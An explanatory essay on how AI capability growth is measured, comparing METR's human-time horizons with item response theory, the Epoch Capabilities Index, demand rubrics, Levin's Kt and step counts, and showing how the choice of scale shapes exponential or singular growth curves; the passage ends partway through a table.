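The horizons in the July 2025 study are out of date, since the best software horizons have risen from under two hours to 12 hours or more. But AI performance is still uneven across tasks. In a January 2026 note, METR put the coffee-making horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, at about two minutes. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 results, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

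Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar point about software and research work, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google indicating that AI systems can handle much shorter tasks there than METR's benchmark suggests. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Slower growth is a stronger challenge to that trend than a lower horizon alone. But the growth data cover only a few months, and the work inside a company can change as its staff hand AI systems different tasks.

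### What a thousand-year task would be

Kwa and colleagues count a month of full-time work as 167 hours, so a ten-year task is about 20,000 hours long and a thousand-year task about two million. If the horizon on METR's chart kept doubling every four months from its February 2026 level of 12 hours, it would reach ten-year tasks in less than four years and thousand-year tasks in less than six, even without faster-than-exponential growth.

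Nobody could measure much longer tasks the way METR measures its current ones. METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, and collecting even an incomplete set of times for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years. For longer tasks, researchers would have to estimate the times or take them from historical cases, such as Shannon's discovery of information theory. Most people would also fail these tasks however long they had. Averaging only successful attempts would make the discovery of information theory a five-year task, even if a thousand other engineers would have failed at it.

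METR's cross-domain study handles failure differently. People succeeded at 72% of the tasks in one computer-use benchmark, so METR divided the task times by 0.72. Suppose one qualified person in a thousand could finish a certain project in a year, and the rest would fail after a year of trying. Averaging only the successful times makes this a one-year task, while dividing by the success rate makes it a thousand-year task. An employer should expect to pay for a thousand years of work before someone succeeds. But a thousand people could try at once and probably have a solution within a year or so, which makes it a strange example of a long task. If nobody could succeed, averaging the successful times would give no answer, and dividing by the success rate would give infinity.

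The two rules give nearly the same results when most people succeed, as they do on short tasks, but the results differ more as human success rates fall. The shape of the growth curve at very long horizons could therefore depend on which rule METR chose.

The total labour that a team puts into a project can greatly overstate the project's length on METR's time-horizon scale, which is about serial work. If a hundred people work on a project for ten years, they put in a thousand years of labour, but no chain of steps in the project can be longer than ten years.

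People on long projects also get feedback from managers, colleagues and customers. In a note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or do the whole job independently. METR concludes that there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involve multi-turn exchanges with a person. The difference could be large, since an AI that is corrected every week has to stay on course for only a week at a time, while one working alone could spend years building on an early mistake.

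### METR's limitations and the case for human time

According to METR's January 2026 note, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a company can give AI all its shorter tasks, since some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation. Even if people had to step in half as often, the remaining failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

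METR's choice of tasks may favour AI systems too. Its researchers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do within a year or two. AI companies can also train models on almost any kind of task that a program can score, by rewarding correct results. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that this makes benchmarks systematically overestimate AI capabilities, because a problem with a known test for success is usually easier than one without. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a company could raise its models' horizons by training on similar material, even unintentionally.

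METR nonetheless stands by the growth rate it found, because the scale covers such a wide range. The rise from GPT-2's two seconds to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours is more than 14 doublings, so if one of these horizons were wrong by a factor of two, the average doubling time between them would change by only about 7%. METR therefore doesn't mind whether GPT-2's horizon was really half a second or three seconds. This defence works for the average pace over many years, but it is much weaker for a change in pace over the last two or three doublings, where an error of the same size could create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

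Employers and governments already measure hours of work, so human time also has a meaning outside the test. Researchers can estimate an AI system's ability and task difficulty without human times, but the resulting score has no obvious connection to anything those institutions measure. Kwa and colleagues used human times to compare costs, and found that more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. They chose a one-month horizon as a milestone partly because new employees often start to be useful after about a month. *How to game the METR plot*, despite its criticisms, credits METR with moving attention from accuracy to task length, which it considers a better guide to the effects of automation.

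## Ways to define difficulty without human performance

When AI capability is measured by how long tasks take people, the shape of the growth curve may depend partly on how human times rise with difficulty. One way to check is to measure the same AI systems on a difficulty scale that doesn't use human performance. Researchers can estimate difficulty from AI systems' own results, rate what each task demands, calculate how long a blind search for the solution would take, or count a task's steps and choices. These methods don't all support the same conclusions about growth.

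### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the comparisons they support. Three of his types matter for AI progress.

| Scale | What has meaning | Everyday example | What it can show about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Places in a race | One system is better than another |
| Interval | Order and the size of gaps | Degrees Celsius | This year's gain was larger than last year's |
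| Ratio | Order, gaps and multiples, counted from a true zero | Metres, seconds, kelvins | Capability doubled |

Suppose the best AI system scores 10 one year, 20 the next and 40 the year after. On a ratio scale, capability doubled every year, which is exponential growth. On an interval scale, the zero is arbitrary, so 110, 120 and 140 would describe the same systems equally well. The second gain is still twice the first, but the score no longer doubles each year. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters, so the scores could also be 1, 2 and 3, which show no acceleration. A claim that capability doubles every seven months therefore needs a ratio scale.

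A measure can be a ratio scale for one quantity but not for another. *General capability*, an essay arguing that charts of AI capability have no good vertical axis, points out that benchmark scores are already ratio scales, since 20% is double 10%. But this ratio compares numbers of correct answers, and a system with twice as many isn't necessarily twice as capable. Likewise, a two-hour task isn't necessarily twice as difficult as a one-hour task.

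### Estimating difficulty from AI results

Item response theory can estimate difficulty without timing anyone. Its standard formula is:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

Here p is the probability that a test-taker gets an item right, θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply p rises as θ passes b. When θ equals b, the test-taker succeeds half the time. Nobody needs to know θ, b or a beforehand, because a computer adjusts them together until the predicted results come as close as possible to the real ones.

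For example, suppose system A scores 50% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one, while system B scores 88% and 50%. Let a be 1 for both tests. Since σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(−2) is 0.12, A's ability must equal the easy test's difficulty and lie two units below the hard test's. If the easy test has difficulty 0, then A has ability 0 and the hard test has difficulty 2. B scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability is 2. This also matches B's 88% on the easy test, because σ(2) is 0.88.

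Suppose system C takes only the hard test and scores 88%. Its ability is 4, so the formula predicts a score of σ(4), or 98%, on the easy test. Researchers can use overlaps like this to compare systems that have never taken the same test.

These difficulties don't depend on human performance, but their zero and unit are arbitrary. Giving the easy test a difficulty of 100 instead of 0 would raise every other ability and difficulty by 100 and leave the predictions unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving a would also leave them unchanged.

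The spacing is a convention too, if the formula may change. Replace each ability θ with A = e^θ and each difficulty b with D = e^b. With a equal to 1, the formula becomes:

p = A/(A + D)

This formula is as simple as the original and predicts exactly the same scores, but it changes the three systems' abilities from 0, 2 and 4 to 1, 7.4 and 54.6. If the systems came out a year apart, ability grew linearly according to the original formula and exponentially according to this one.

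METR's success curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon as ability, so the exponential growth METR finds in time horizons is linear growth in ability.

With the logistic formula fixed, item response theory gives an interval scale. Without that agreement, the results support only an order.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses this method to combine many benchmarks into one index. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, so that there was enough overlap to link the benchmarks. They fitted the formula without using release dates, computing power or human times.

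Item response theory normally uses answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on a whole benchmark because results for individual questions often aren't available. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the estimates.

To fix the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. Choosing another benchmark as the anchor made little difference to the results. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models had done well on them. When every model scores close to zero, a benchmark that is slightly too hard for them gets about the same scores as one that is far too hard.

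The current index uses the same formula but estimates a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI then shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to its *Methodology*. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The zero point is arbitrary, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

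The same gain in ability can raise scores by different amounts on two equally difficult benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML but about 13 on ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. Scores on ARC-AGI could therefore jump within a few months while ability rose at the usual pace.

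Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In Stevens's terms, the *FAQ* claims that this is an interval scale, and that claim depends on the logistic formula. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which scores rise in a straight line with ability until they reach 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic formula, but the logistic formula did slightly better on two other measures of fit.

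These two formulas can imply quite different spacing. On a single benchmark, the straight-line formula treats a rise from 88% to 98% as the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 60%, while the logistic formula treats the first gain as nearly five times as large. Using many benchmarks of different difficulty reduces this disagreement, because a model that scores near 100% on one benchmark may score near 50% on another. But benchmark scores can't show which spacing is correct.

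The spacing of the scale also affects informal judgements about progress. In a version of the analysis that included models from before 2023, Ho and colleagues found that ability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about one unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people had been less impressed by the later jump. The researchers suggest that the models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made progress less noticeable, and that their estimates for early models are less reliable. There may also be no definite answer to which jump was larger, because a scale compressed towards the top could make the two equal and, with a suitably adjusted formula, predict the same benchmark scores.

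Difficulty on the Epoch index also depends on which AI systems take the tests. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models can't score highly on it. If no model could read an analogue clock, a clock-reading test would rank as harder than a university physics exam that some models pass. If developers then added millions of clock pictures to their training data, new models would pass the clock test and its estimated difficulty would fall, even though the test was the same. Earlier models' index scores can also shift when Epoch adds new results, even if nobody retests those models.

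The tests that are hard for people can differ from those that are hard for AI systems, and a single difficulty scale can't represent this. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an attempt to add human results to the index. Some benchmarks were trivial for people but hard for AI models, so the analysis modeled each test-taker with four abilities instead of one. A single ability can also miss differences among AI models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on software problems and worse on identifying locations from images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

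Item response theory defines difficulty by AI performance instead of human performance. It is useful for comparing AI systems, and it provides a check on the time horizon because it doesn't require timing people. But it can't give the difficulty of a task that no AI system has tried, and the difficulties it gives depend on the AI systems tested as well as on the tasks.

### Rating what a task demands

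In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question directly, so their method doesn't depend on comparing AI systems with one another. They argue that item response theory works well for people because the human population changes slowly, whereas new AI models can change the results within months. For example, one group of researchers found three underlying abilities in language models' scores, while another found one.

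They wrote 18 rubrics, or scoring guides, each describing one kind of demand at levels from 0 to 5+, with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied every rubric to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced almost 290,000 ratings.

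A question can require a lot of one ability and none of another. In one psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question could be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for reasoning with quantities.

To find an AI system's ability on one rubric, the researchers select the questions on which no other demand has a higher level. They then fit the same kind of curve as before:

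p = σ(s(θ − l))

The level l comes from the rubric, so a single system's results are enough to estimate the two unknowns, the system's ability θ and the slope s. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should succeed half the time at level 4.3. With an illustrative slope of 1, it would succeed 79% of the time at level 3 and 33% of the time at level 5.

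This ability doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower its overall accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

The rubrics also separate some forms of difficulty that a single score combines. A test-taker who must get ten simple additions all right is more likely to fail than one who must get a single addition right, but none of the ten requires more reasoning. The longer exercise therefore gets a higher level for volume, the rubric that covers length, but the same level for reasoning with quantities.

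The ratings predict AI performance well. Zhou and colleagues used them to forecast whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. These forecasts were better than those of methods that learn directly from the text of the questions, especially for types of task and benchmarks that the forecasting system hadn't seen before.

However, the levels depend heavily on human judgement. Zhou and colleagues adapted the list of abilities from research on human psychology, animal psychology and AI. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that all such lists reflect a particular culture, partly because people must be able to understand them.

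As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question of level l correctly, which means one in ten at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in a thousand at level 4. For the knowledge rubrics, the researchers based the levels on stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study, and consulted statistics on how many people reach each stage. They didn't measure success rates by giving the questions to thousands of people.

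The rubric for volume also depends on human time. Its level is proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need, which is very close to METR's scale.

Five of the paper's authors also checked GPT-4o's ratings by rating a sample of 900 items themselves. Three of them rated each item, and they discussed any large disagreements. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, their agreement with each other averaged 0.83 before the discussions, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. This suggests that people and GPT-4o apply the rubrics in much the same way, but it doesn't show that one person in a thousand would succeed at level 4.

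Zhou and colleagues claim that their rubrics form ratio scales, on which level 0 means that a question makes no demand of the kind being rated and level 6 should demand twice as much as level 3. They say that doubling the level halves the logarithm of the odds of success. But their curve doesn't have this property, because each extra level lowers the log odds by the same amount. For a system with an ability of 4.3, the log odds are proportional to 2.3 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 4, so doubling the level reduces them to about an eighth instead of a half.

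Under the rule about human success, each level makes success ten times rarer, so the levels could form an interval scale if GPT-4o estimated rarity accurately from a written description. Nobody has shown that it does, so it is safer to treat the levels as ordinal.

Tying the scale to people also limits how far it can extend. Zhou and colleagues say that their scales have no upper limit and that researchers could add levels for more powerful AI systems. But by the rule of thumb, only about one person in the world could succeed at level 11. Nobody alive would be able to answer a level 12 question, so human success rates couldn't distinguish it from a level 20 question.

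Demand rubrics therefore do not depend on other AI systems, but they still measure difficulty relative to people. They use an estimate of how many people would succeed at a task instead of the time people need to complete it.

### Measuring the search for a solution

Computer scientists can define difficulty without test-takers. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits usually require a program about as long as the digits themselves. This measure ignores running time, so data can count as simple even if the shortest program takes a billion years to produce it.

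The mathematician Leonid Levin introduced a measure, Kt, that includes running time. For a solution x, it is:

Kt(x) = the lowest value of |p| + log₂ t, over all programs p that output x

Here |p| is the length of the program in bits and t is the number of steps it takes. Suppose the best program for a problem is 20 bits long and runs for 2^10 steps. The base-2 logarithm of 2^10 is 10, so the solution has a Kt of 20 + 10 = 30.

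Kt is closely related to how long it takes to find a solution when all you know about the problem is how to check an answer. In 1973, Levin described a way to do this, called universal search, which runs every possible program in rounds. In round k, a program p that is |p| bits long gets 2^(k−|p|) steps, so the number of steps halves with each extra bit of length and doubles with each new round.

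The 20-bit program gets one step in round 20, two in round 21 and four in round 22. In round 30 it gets 2^10, or 1,024, steps, which is just enough to finish. If no program is also the beginning of a longer one, all the programs in round 30 together take at most 2^30 steps, or about a billion. The earlier rounds together take at most another billion. Finding the program therefore takes on the order of a billion steps, although running it takes only 1,024. Each increase of one in Kt doubles the number of steps the search takes.

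Kt also separates the difficulty of having the right idea from the difficulty of carrying it out, whereas human time combines them. A 10-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps, like a long calculation by hand, has a Kt of 30. So does a 29-bit program that runs for two steps, like a geometry problem that depends on one unlikely idea.

In the late 1990s, José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who later worked on the demand rubrics, used a variant of Kt to build an intelligence test called the C-test. Test-takers must give the next letter in a series. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9. Each letter is three places after the last, so the next is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between one series that runs backwards from a and another that moves forward from a two letters at a time, so the next letter is g.

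Hernández-Orallo defined a small abstract computer, used it to generate letter series, and calculated each one's complexity, which set its difficulty before anyone took the test. He kept only series with one clearly simplest explanation, since otherwise several answers might be equally defensible. People tended to do worse on more complex series, and their scores correlated with their results on a conventional intelligence test. A scale defined without people can thus match human difficulty quite well, at least for one narrow kind of problem. But a program written only to continue letter series could also get a high score.

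Kt still depends on the choice of computer or programming language. If a language has a built-in command for moving three letters along the alphabet, the program for a, d, g, j becomes shorter. A program that translates one language into another limits how much Kt can differ between them, but this limit may be hundreds of bits or more. A difference of that size hardly matters for a solution with a complexity of a million bits, but it can reverse the order of letter series with complexities of 9 and 12.

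A larger problem is that universal search starts without any knowledge. Suppose a programmer solves one of METR's eight-hour tasks with a program of 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. This shows that Kt is at most 80,000 plus the logarithm of the running time. The true value could be much lower, but nobody knows how to calculate it for a program of this size. Even if a program a tenth as long could solve the task, universal search could take around 2^8,000 steps to find it, far more than any computer could run. The programmer needs only eight hours because they already know the programming language, the available libraries and how people have solved similar problems.

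Researchers could instead define Kt relative to a body of knowledge, counting only the extra bits that a solver with that knowledge would need. This would be closer to the difficulty that people and AI systems face, but they would have to decide which knowledge to include. Different tasks would be easy for an AI model trained on much of the public internet and for an engineer who has worked on one codebase for five years, so difficulty would again depend on the solver.

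On one computer, Kt is a ratio scale measured in bits, with a true zero and a definite unit. Changing the computer can alter different tasks' values by different amounts, so only large differences in Kt are reliable across computers. Even on one computer, difficulty has two natural ratio scales, bits and search steps. A task with a Kt of 60 bits has twice the Kt of a task with 30, but universal search takes about a billion times as many steps to solve it. If AI systems gained ten bits of Kt every year, their progress would be linear in bits and exponential in search steps.

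Of the four approaches, Kt comes closest to intrinsic difficulty because it depends only on a solution and a computer. It is also the hardest to measure on realistic tasks.

### Counting steps and choices

A simpler approach is to count features of the task itself. If a solver has to make d choices in a row and has b options each time, the number of possible paths is:

N = b^d

Here b is the branching factor and d is the depth of the search. With ten options at each of six steps, there are a million paths. In chess, each player has 20 possible first moves, so the game can reach 400 positions after one move each.

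Skilled solvers don't look at every path. Someone who can recognise the two most promising options at each of those six steps has to consider only 64 paths instead of a million. The branching factor in practice therefore depends on who is solving the problem. But a solver who ignores most options may miss an unusual one that works.

The number of steps can also depend on the method. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions. A person who notices that they form 50 pairs, each adding up to 101, needs only one multiplication. One person's solution may therefore have many more steps than the problem requires.

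Mathematicians can sometimes prove the minimum number of steps needed to solve a problem. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With three pegs and n discs, the minimum number of moves is 2^n − 1, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 1,048,575 for 20. This minimum is the same whether a person or an AI system solves the puzzle. Such proofs are rare, though, and nobody could give one for the number of steps needed to find a particular software bug.

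Even an exact minimum may be a poor measure of difficulty. One short rule solves Towers of Hanoi with any number of discs, so a solver who knows it needs no new ideas for a larger puzzle. Going from 10 discs to 20 multiplies the number of moves by about a thousand but raises Kt by only about 10. The larger puzzle just takes longer for a computer program that makes no mistakes, but it may be practically impossible for a person or AI system that occasionally makes one.

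Zhou and colleagues considered using structural counts to set the levels for their rubrics, for example by generating problems with more and more reasoning steps. They decided against it because each type of problem would have its own scale, with no way to compare the scales. A logic puzzle that takes 20 steps isn't necessarily as difficult as a Towers of Hanoi problem that takes 20 moves.

Counts of steps or paths are ratio scales, because 200 steps is exactly twice 100, but they usually only rank problems by difficulty, and only within one type of problem. Their main advantage is that researchers can generate puzzles of almost any size and score them automatically, even at sizes where timing people is impractical. But a growth curve measured in discs would describe progress only at Towers of Hanoi, because no known rule converts discs into the difficulty of designing an experiment or repairing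 a large program.

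## How a change of scale changes the growth curve

Suppose AI systems gained the same number of points every year on an agreed intrinsic scale of difficulty. Their time horizon could still grow exponentially, grow faster than that, or reach infinity at a definite date, depending on how long people need for tasks at each level of difficulty.

### One steady gain, three growth curves

Let D be the difficulty of a task. As in item response theory, an AI system with ability θ succeeds half the time at tasks of difficulty θ. Ability starts at zero and rises by g points a year, so θ = gt. Let T(D) be the time people take over a task of difficulty D. A system's 50% time horizon is the human time for tasks of difficulty θ:

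h(t) = T(gt)

The horizon's growth curve therefore has the same shape as the curve of human time against difficulty. Three examples show how much this shape can vary. In each, T₀ is the human time at difficulty zero.

In the first, each extra point of difficulty multiplies human time by the same factor, so T = T₀e^(cD). The horizon, h = T₀e^(cgt), then grows exponentially with a doubling time of (ln 2)/(cg).

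In the second case, the logarithm of T/T₀ is proportional to D², so T = T₀e^(cD²) and h = T₀e^(cg²t²). The proportional growth rate, 2cg²t, keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential. But the horizon h is still finite at every date.

In the third, human time rises without limit as difficulty approaches a finite level D*:

T = T₀/(1 − D/D*)

The horizon is h = T₀/(1 − gt/D*), which is hyperbolic growth and reaches infinity at t = D*/g.

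The table gives the horizon in hours, assuming that ability rises by ten points a year, T₀ is one hour, and D* is 40 points. The other constants make all three horizons equal four hours at the end of year three.

| Year | Ability | log T linear in D | log T proportional to D² | T = T₀/(1 − D/D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
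| 3.5 | 35 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 39 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 6.3 | 11.8 | infinite |
| 5 | 50 | 10.1 | 47 | infinite |
| 6 | 60 | 16 | 256 | infinite |

For the first three years, the three horizons never differ by more than about 40%. In the last column, the horizon becomes infinite in year four because every task, however long it takes people, has a difficulty below 40, so a system with an ability of 40 succeeds at least half the time on all of them. The AI systems improve as usual that year and gain another ten points in the following year.

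Towers of Hanoi fits the first pattern almost exactly if D is the number of discs, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. The second pattern can arise if harder tasks have both more steps and more options at each step. Ten steps with two options each give 2^10 paths, 20 steps with four options give 2^40, and 30 steps with eight options give 2^90. The exponents 10, 40 and 90 are 10 times the squares of 1, 2 and 3. The time needed to search a fixed share of the paths would rise in the same way as the number of paths.

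The third pattern puts nearly all long tasks in a narrow band of difficulty. Lengthening a task from one hour to ten adds 36 points, from ten hours to 100 adds 3.6, and from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.36. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* says that long research tasks might differ this little for people, but that this is doubtful for AI systems.

Ability need not rise steadily either. In general, the horizon's proportional growth rate is the speed at which ability rises multiplied by the slope of log T against D:

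(1/h) dh/dt = (dθ/dt) × d(log T)/dD

Exponential growth in the horizon only requires this product to stay constant. Suppose human time follows the third pattern, but the horizon quadruples every three years, from one hour to 4, 16 and then 64 hours. Ability would then rise by 30 points in the first three years, 7.5 in the next three and 1.9 in the three after that. METR's exponential trend is therefore compatible with either steady or sharply slowing progress on an intrinsic scale.

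A bend in the mapping from D to T can also bend the trend. Fithian found that difficulty rises very little as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, so steady gains in ability would move the horizon through that range quickly. The trend would appear to speed up and then slow down. The best models crossed most of that range between GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, and o1, with 39 minutes, so some of the fast growth in that period may come from the scale.

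### Linear ratings and exponential strength in chess

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a parallel from chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' scores. Ignoring draws, the chance that player A, rated R_A, beats player B, rated R_B, is:

p = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Now give each player a strength, s = 10^(R/400). The formula becomes:

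p = s_A/(s_A + s_B)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ben Powell of the University of York traces to a 1952 paper. In this model, A's odds of winning equal the ratio of A's strength to its opponent's. An extra 400 Elo points multiplies strength by ten, and an extra 120 points roughly doubles it.

Suppose a chess program gains 120 rating points every year and keeps playing an opponent that started as its equal and never improves. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89%, so its odds of winning double each year, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1. Over the same games, its rating rises linearly while its strength, measured by these odds, rises exponentially.

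According to Ord, some papers claim that chess AI improves only linearly while AI in other fields improves faster. This is roughly true of Elo ratings, but strength grows exponentially in the same data, and he considers it unclear which description is better. In a comment on another article, he prefers strength because the ratio of two players' strengths directly gives the odds of winning, whereas the Elo formula uses three arbitrary constants to make its numbers resemble an older rating system.

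Two well-known charts of AI progress are related in much the same way. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in fairly straight lines, while the time horizon has curved upwards. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that these are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, since the index correlates well with the logarithm of the horizon. The essay also compares horizons with the percentage of METR's tasks that each model completes, and finds one doubling of the horizon for about every six additional percentage points.

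*How to game the METR plot* also calculated horizons from overall scores alone, assuming a slope of 0.7 for every model, and reproduced the exponential trend. Its conclusion that the trend follows almost automatically from METR's method is too strong, because METR measured human times separately from the AI results, and models could have failed at long and short tasks equally often. But the calculation shows how much the curve depends on the spacing of the tasks, since a steady rise in the score becomes exponential growth in the horizon when task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

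*General capability* gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon itself is the measure of capability, this gain of 426 minutes exceeds all earlier progress, from the first computers onwards. Counted in doublings, the gain is 1.3, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison in doublings seems more reasonable, but this only shows that it agrees with people's impressions of the models.

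### What survives a change of scale

Whether growth is exponential depends on the scale. The logarithm of a double exponential grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that is a straight line. Whether a measure blows up, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date, depends less on the scale. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. If one of them reaches infinity at a certain date, the other does so at the same date, so the blow-up integral gives the same result for both.

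A quantity and its logarithm are similar in this sense, though a blow-up can be much harder to see in the logarithm. The earlier horizon starts at one hour and reaches infinity after two years. One second before that date, it is about 63 million hours but has doubled only 26 times. On a chart of doublings, the line would be at 26, even though it would pass every finite number within the next second.

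In the table's first two patterns, human time can grow without limit only if difficulty does, so an infinite horizon would require infinite ability. In the third pattern, human time becomes infinite at a difficulty of 40. An infinite horizon at a finite date could therefore mean either that ability has become infinite or that finite ability is enough for tasks of every length.

Ord describes the same mismatch between narrow and broad measures of AI. A measure of open-ended progress in a single field could reach infinity while a measure covering many fields levelled off, because problems in that one field would be solved and the rest would remain. He suggests that computational efficiency could behave like this. Even unlimited computing power might not let current systems do well at work whose results can't be cleanly scored.

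### When only the measure becomes infinite

Physicists call an infinity in their equations a coordinate singularity if a change of coordinates can remove it, and an essential singularity if no change can. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at its edge, the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates he had used and disappears in others. The infinity at the centre remains in all coordinates, so it is an essential singularity.

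Ord applies this distinction to the mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system does one task an hour and gets 90% right, so it fails once every ten hours on average. If its accuracy rises linearly to 100%, by 2.5 percentage points a month, the mean time between failures goes from 10 hours to 13.3, 20 and 40, and becomes infinite in the fourth month. These are the numbers from the last column of the table, multiplied by ten.

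Ord attributes the infinite mean time between failures to the measure, since a system that gets everything right is unusual but not paradoxical. If the error rate halved every month instead, the mean time between failures would grow exponentially and accuracy would never reach 100%.

The choice between the two measures isn't completely neutral. In item response theory, a success rate of 100% corresponds to infinite ability, because the logistic curve never reaches 1. On that scale, the last step to perfect accuracy would require an infinite gain in ability. Anyone who calls a singularity an artefact has to argue that the scale without the infinity describes the system at least as well.

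This argument is convincing for chess. *General capability* points out that the best chess programs would never lose to a human, even over thousands of games, so their odds against people are effectively infinite. If researchers estimate the programs' strength and Elo rating only from games against people, those are effectively infinite too. Few would call the programs infinitely better at chess, since a stronger opponent could still beat them. The infinite rating means that games against people can no longer measure how much these programs differ in strength.

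Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. An AI system with an infinite horizon could still be unable to keep learning, learn from few examples or be creative, because the benchmark doesn't test these abilities. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less computing power. Ord also doubts that an infinite horizon would make each round of AI research much shorter, because the horizon measures the length of tasks and not the speed of work.

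### Why the logarithm of time might be a natural scale

In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, the AI researcher Jacob Hilton gives a reason to measure tasks by the logarithm of their length. His idea is that a longer task has more subtasks and is therefore more likely to contain a very hard one. He approximates the difficulty of the whole task by that of its hardest subtask.

His model works like a lottery. The task draws n_T random numbers, one for each subtask, and the AI system draws n_M numbers from the same distribution. The system completes the task if its highest number beats the task's highest number. Each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest overall, so the system's chance of success is:

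p = n_M/(n_M + n_T) = σ(log n_M − log n_T)

If the number of subtasks is proportional to human time, this is METR's success curve with a slope β of exactly 1. A system with a two-hour horizon should then complete 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The logarithm of human time serves as a task's Elo rating, and human time itself is the task's strength.

Hilton compared the predicted slope with those in METR's original data. The slopes for 14 AI systems ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and averaged 0.86. Hilton expected them to fall slightly below 1 because errors in the human times flatten the curve. The slope for people was only 0.56. The agreement for AI systems is encouraging for a model with so few assumptions, but it doesn't rule out other curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lowered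 recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Hilton's model also does not determine the intrinsic scale, because only the order of the random numbers matters. The next table shows the average difficulty of the hardest subtask for three distributions of subtask difficulty. The exponential distribution in the table has an average of 1, and each extra point of difficulty makes subtasks rarer by the same factor. The normal distribution (the bell curve) has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

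| Subtasks | Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
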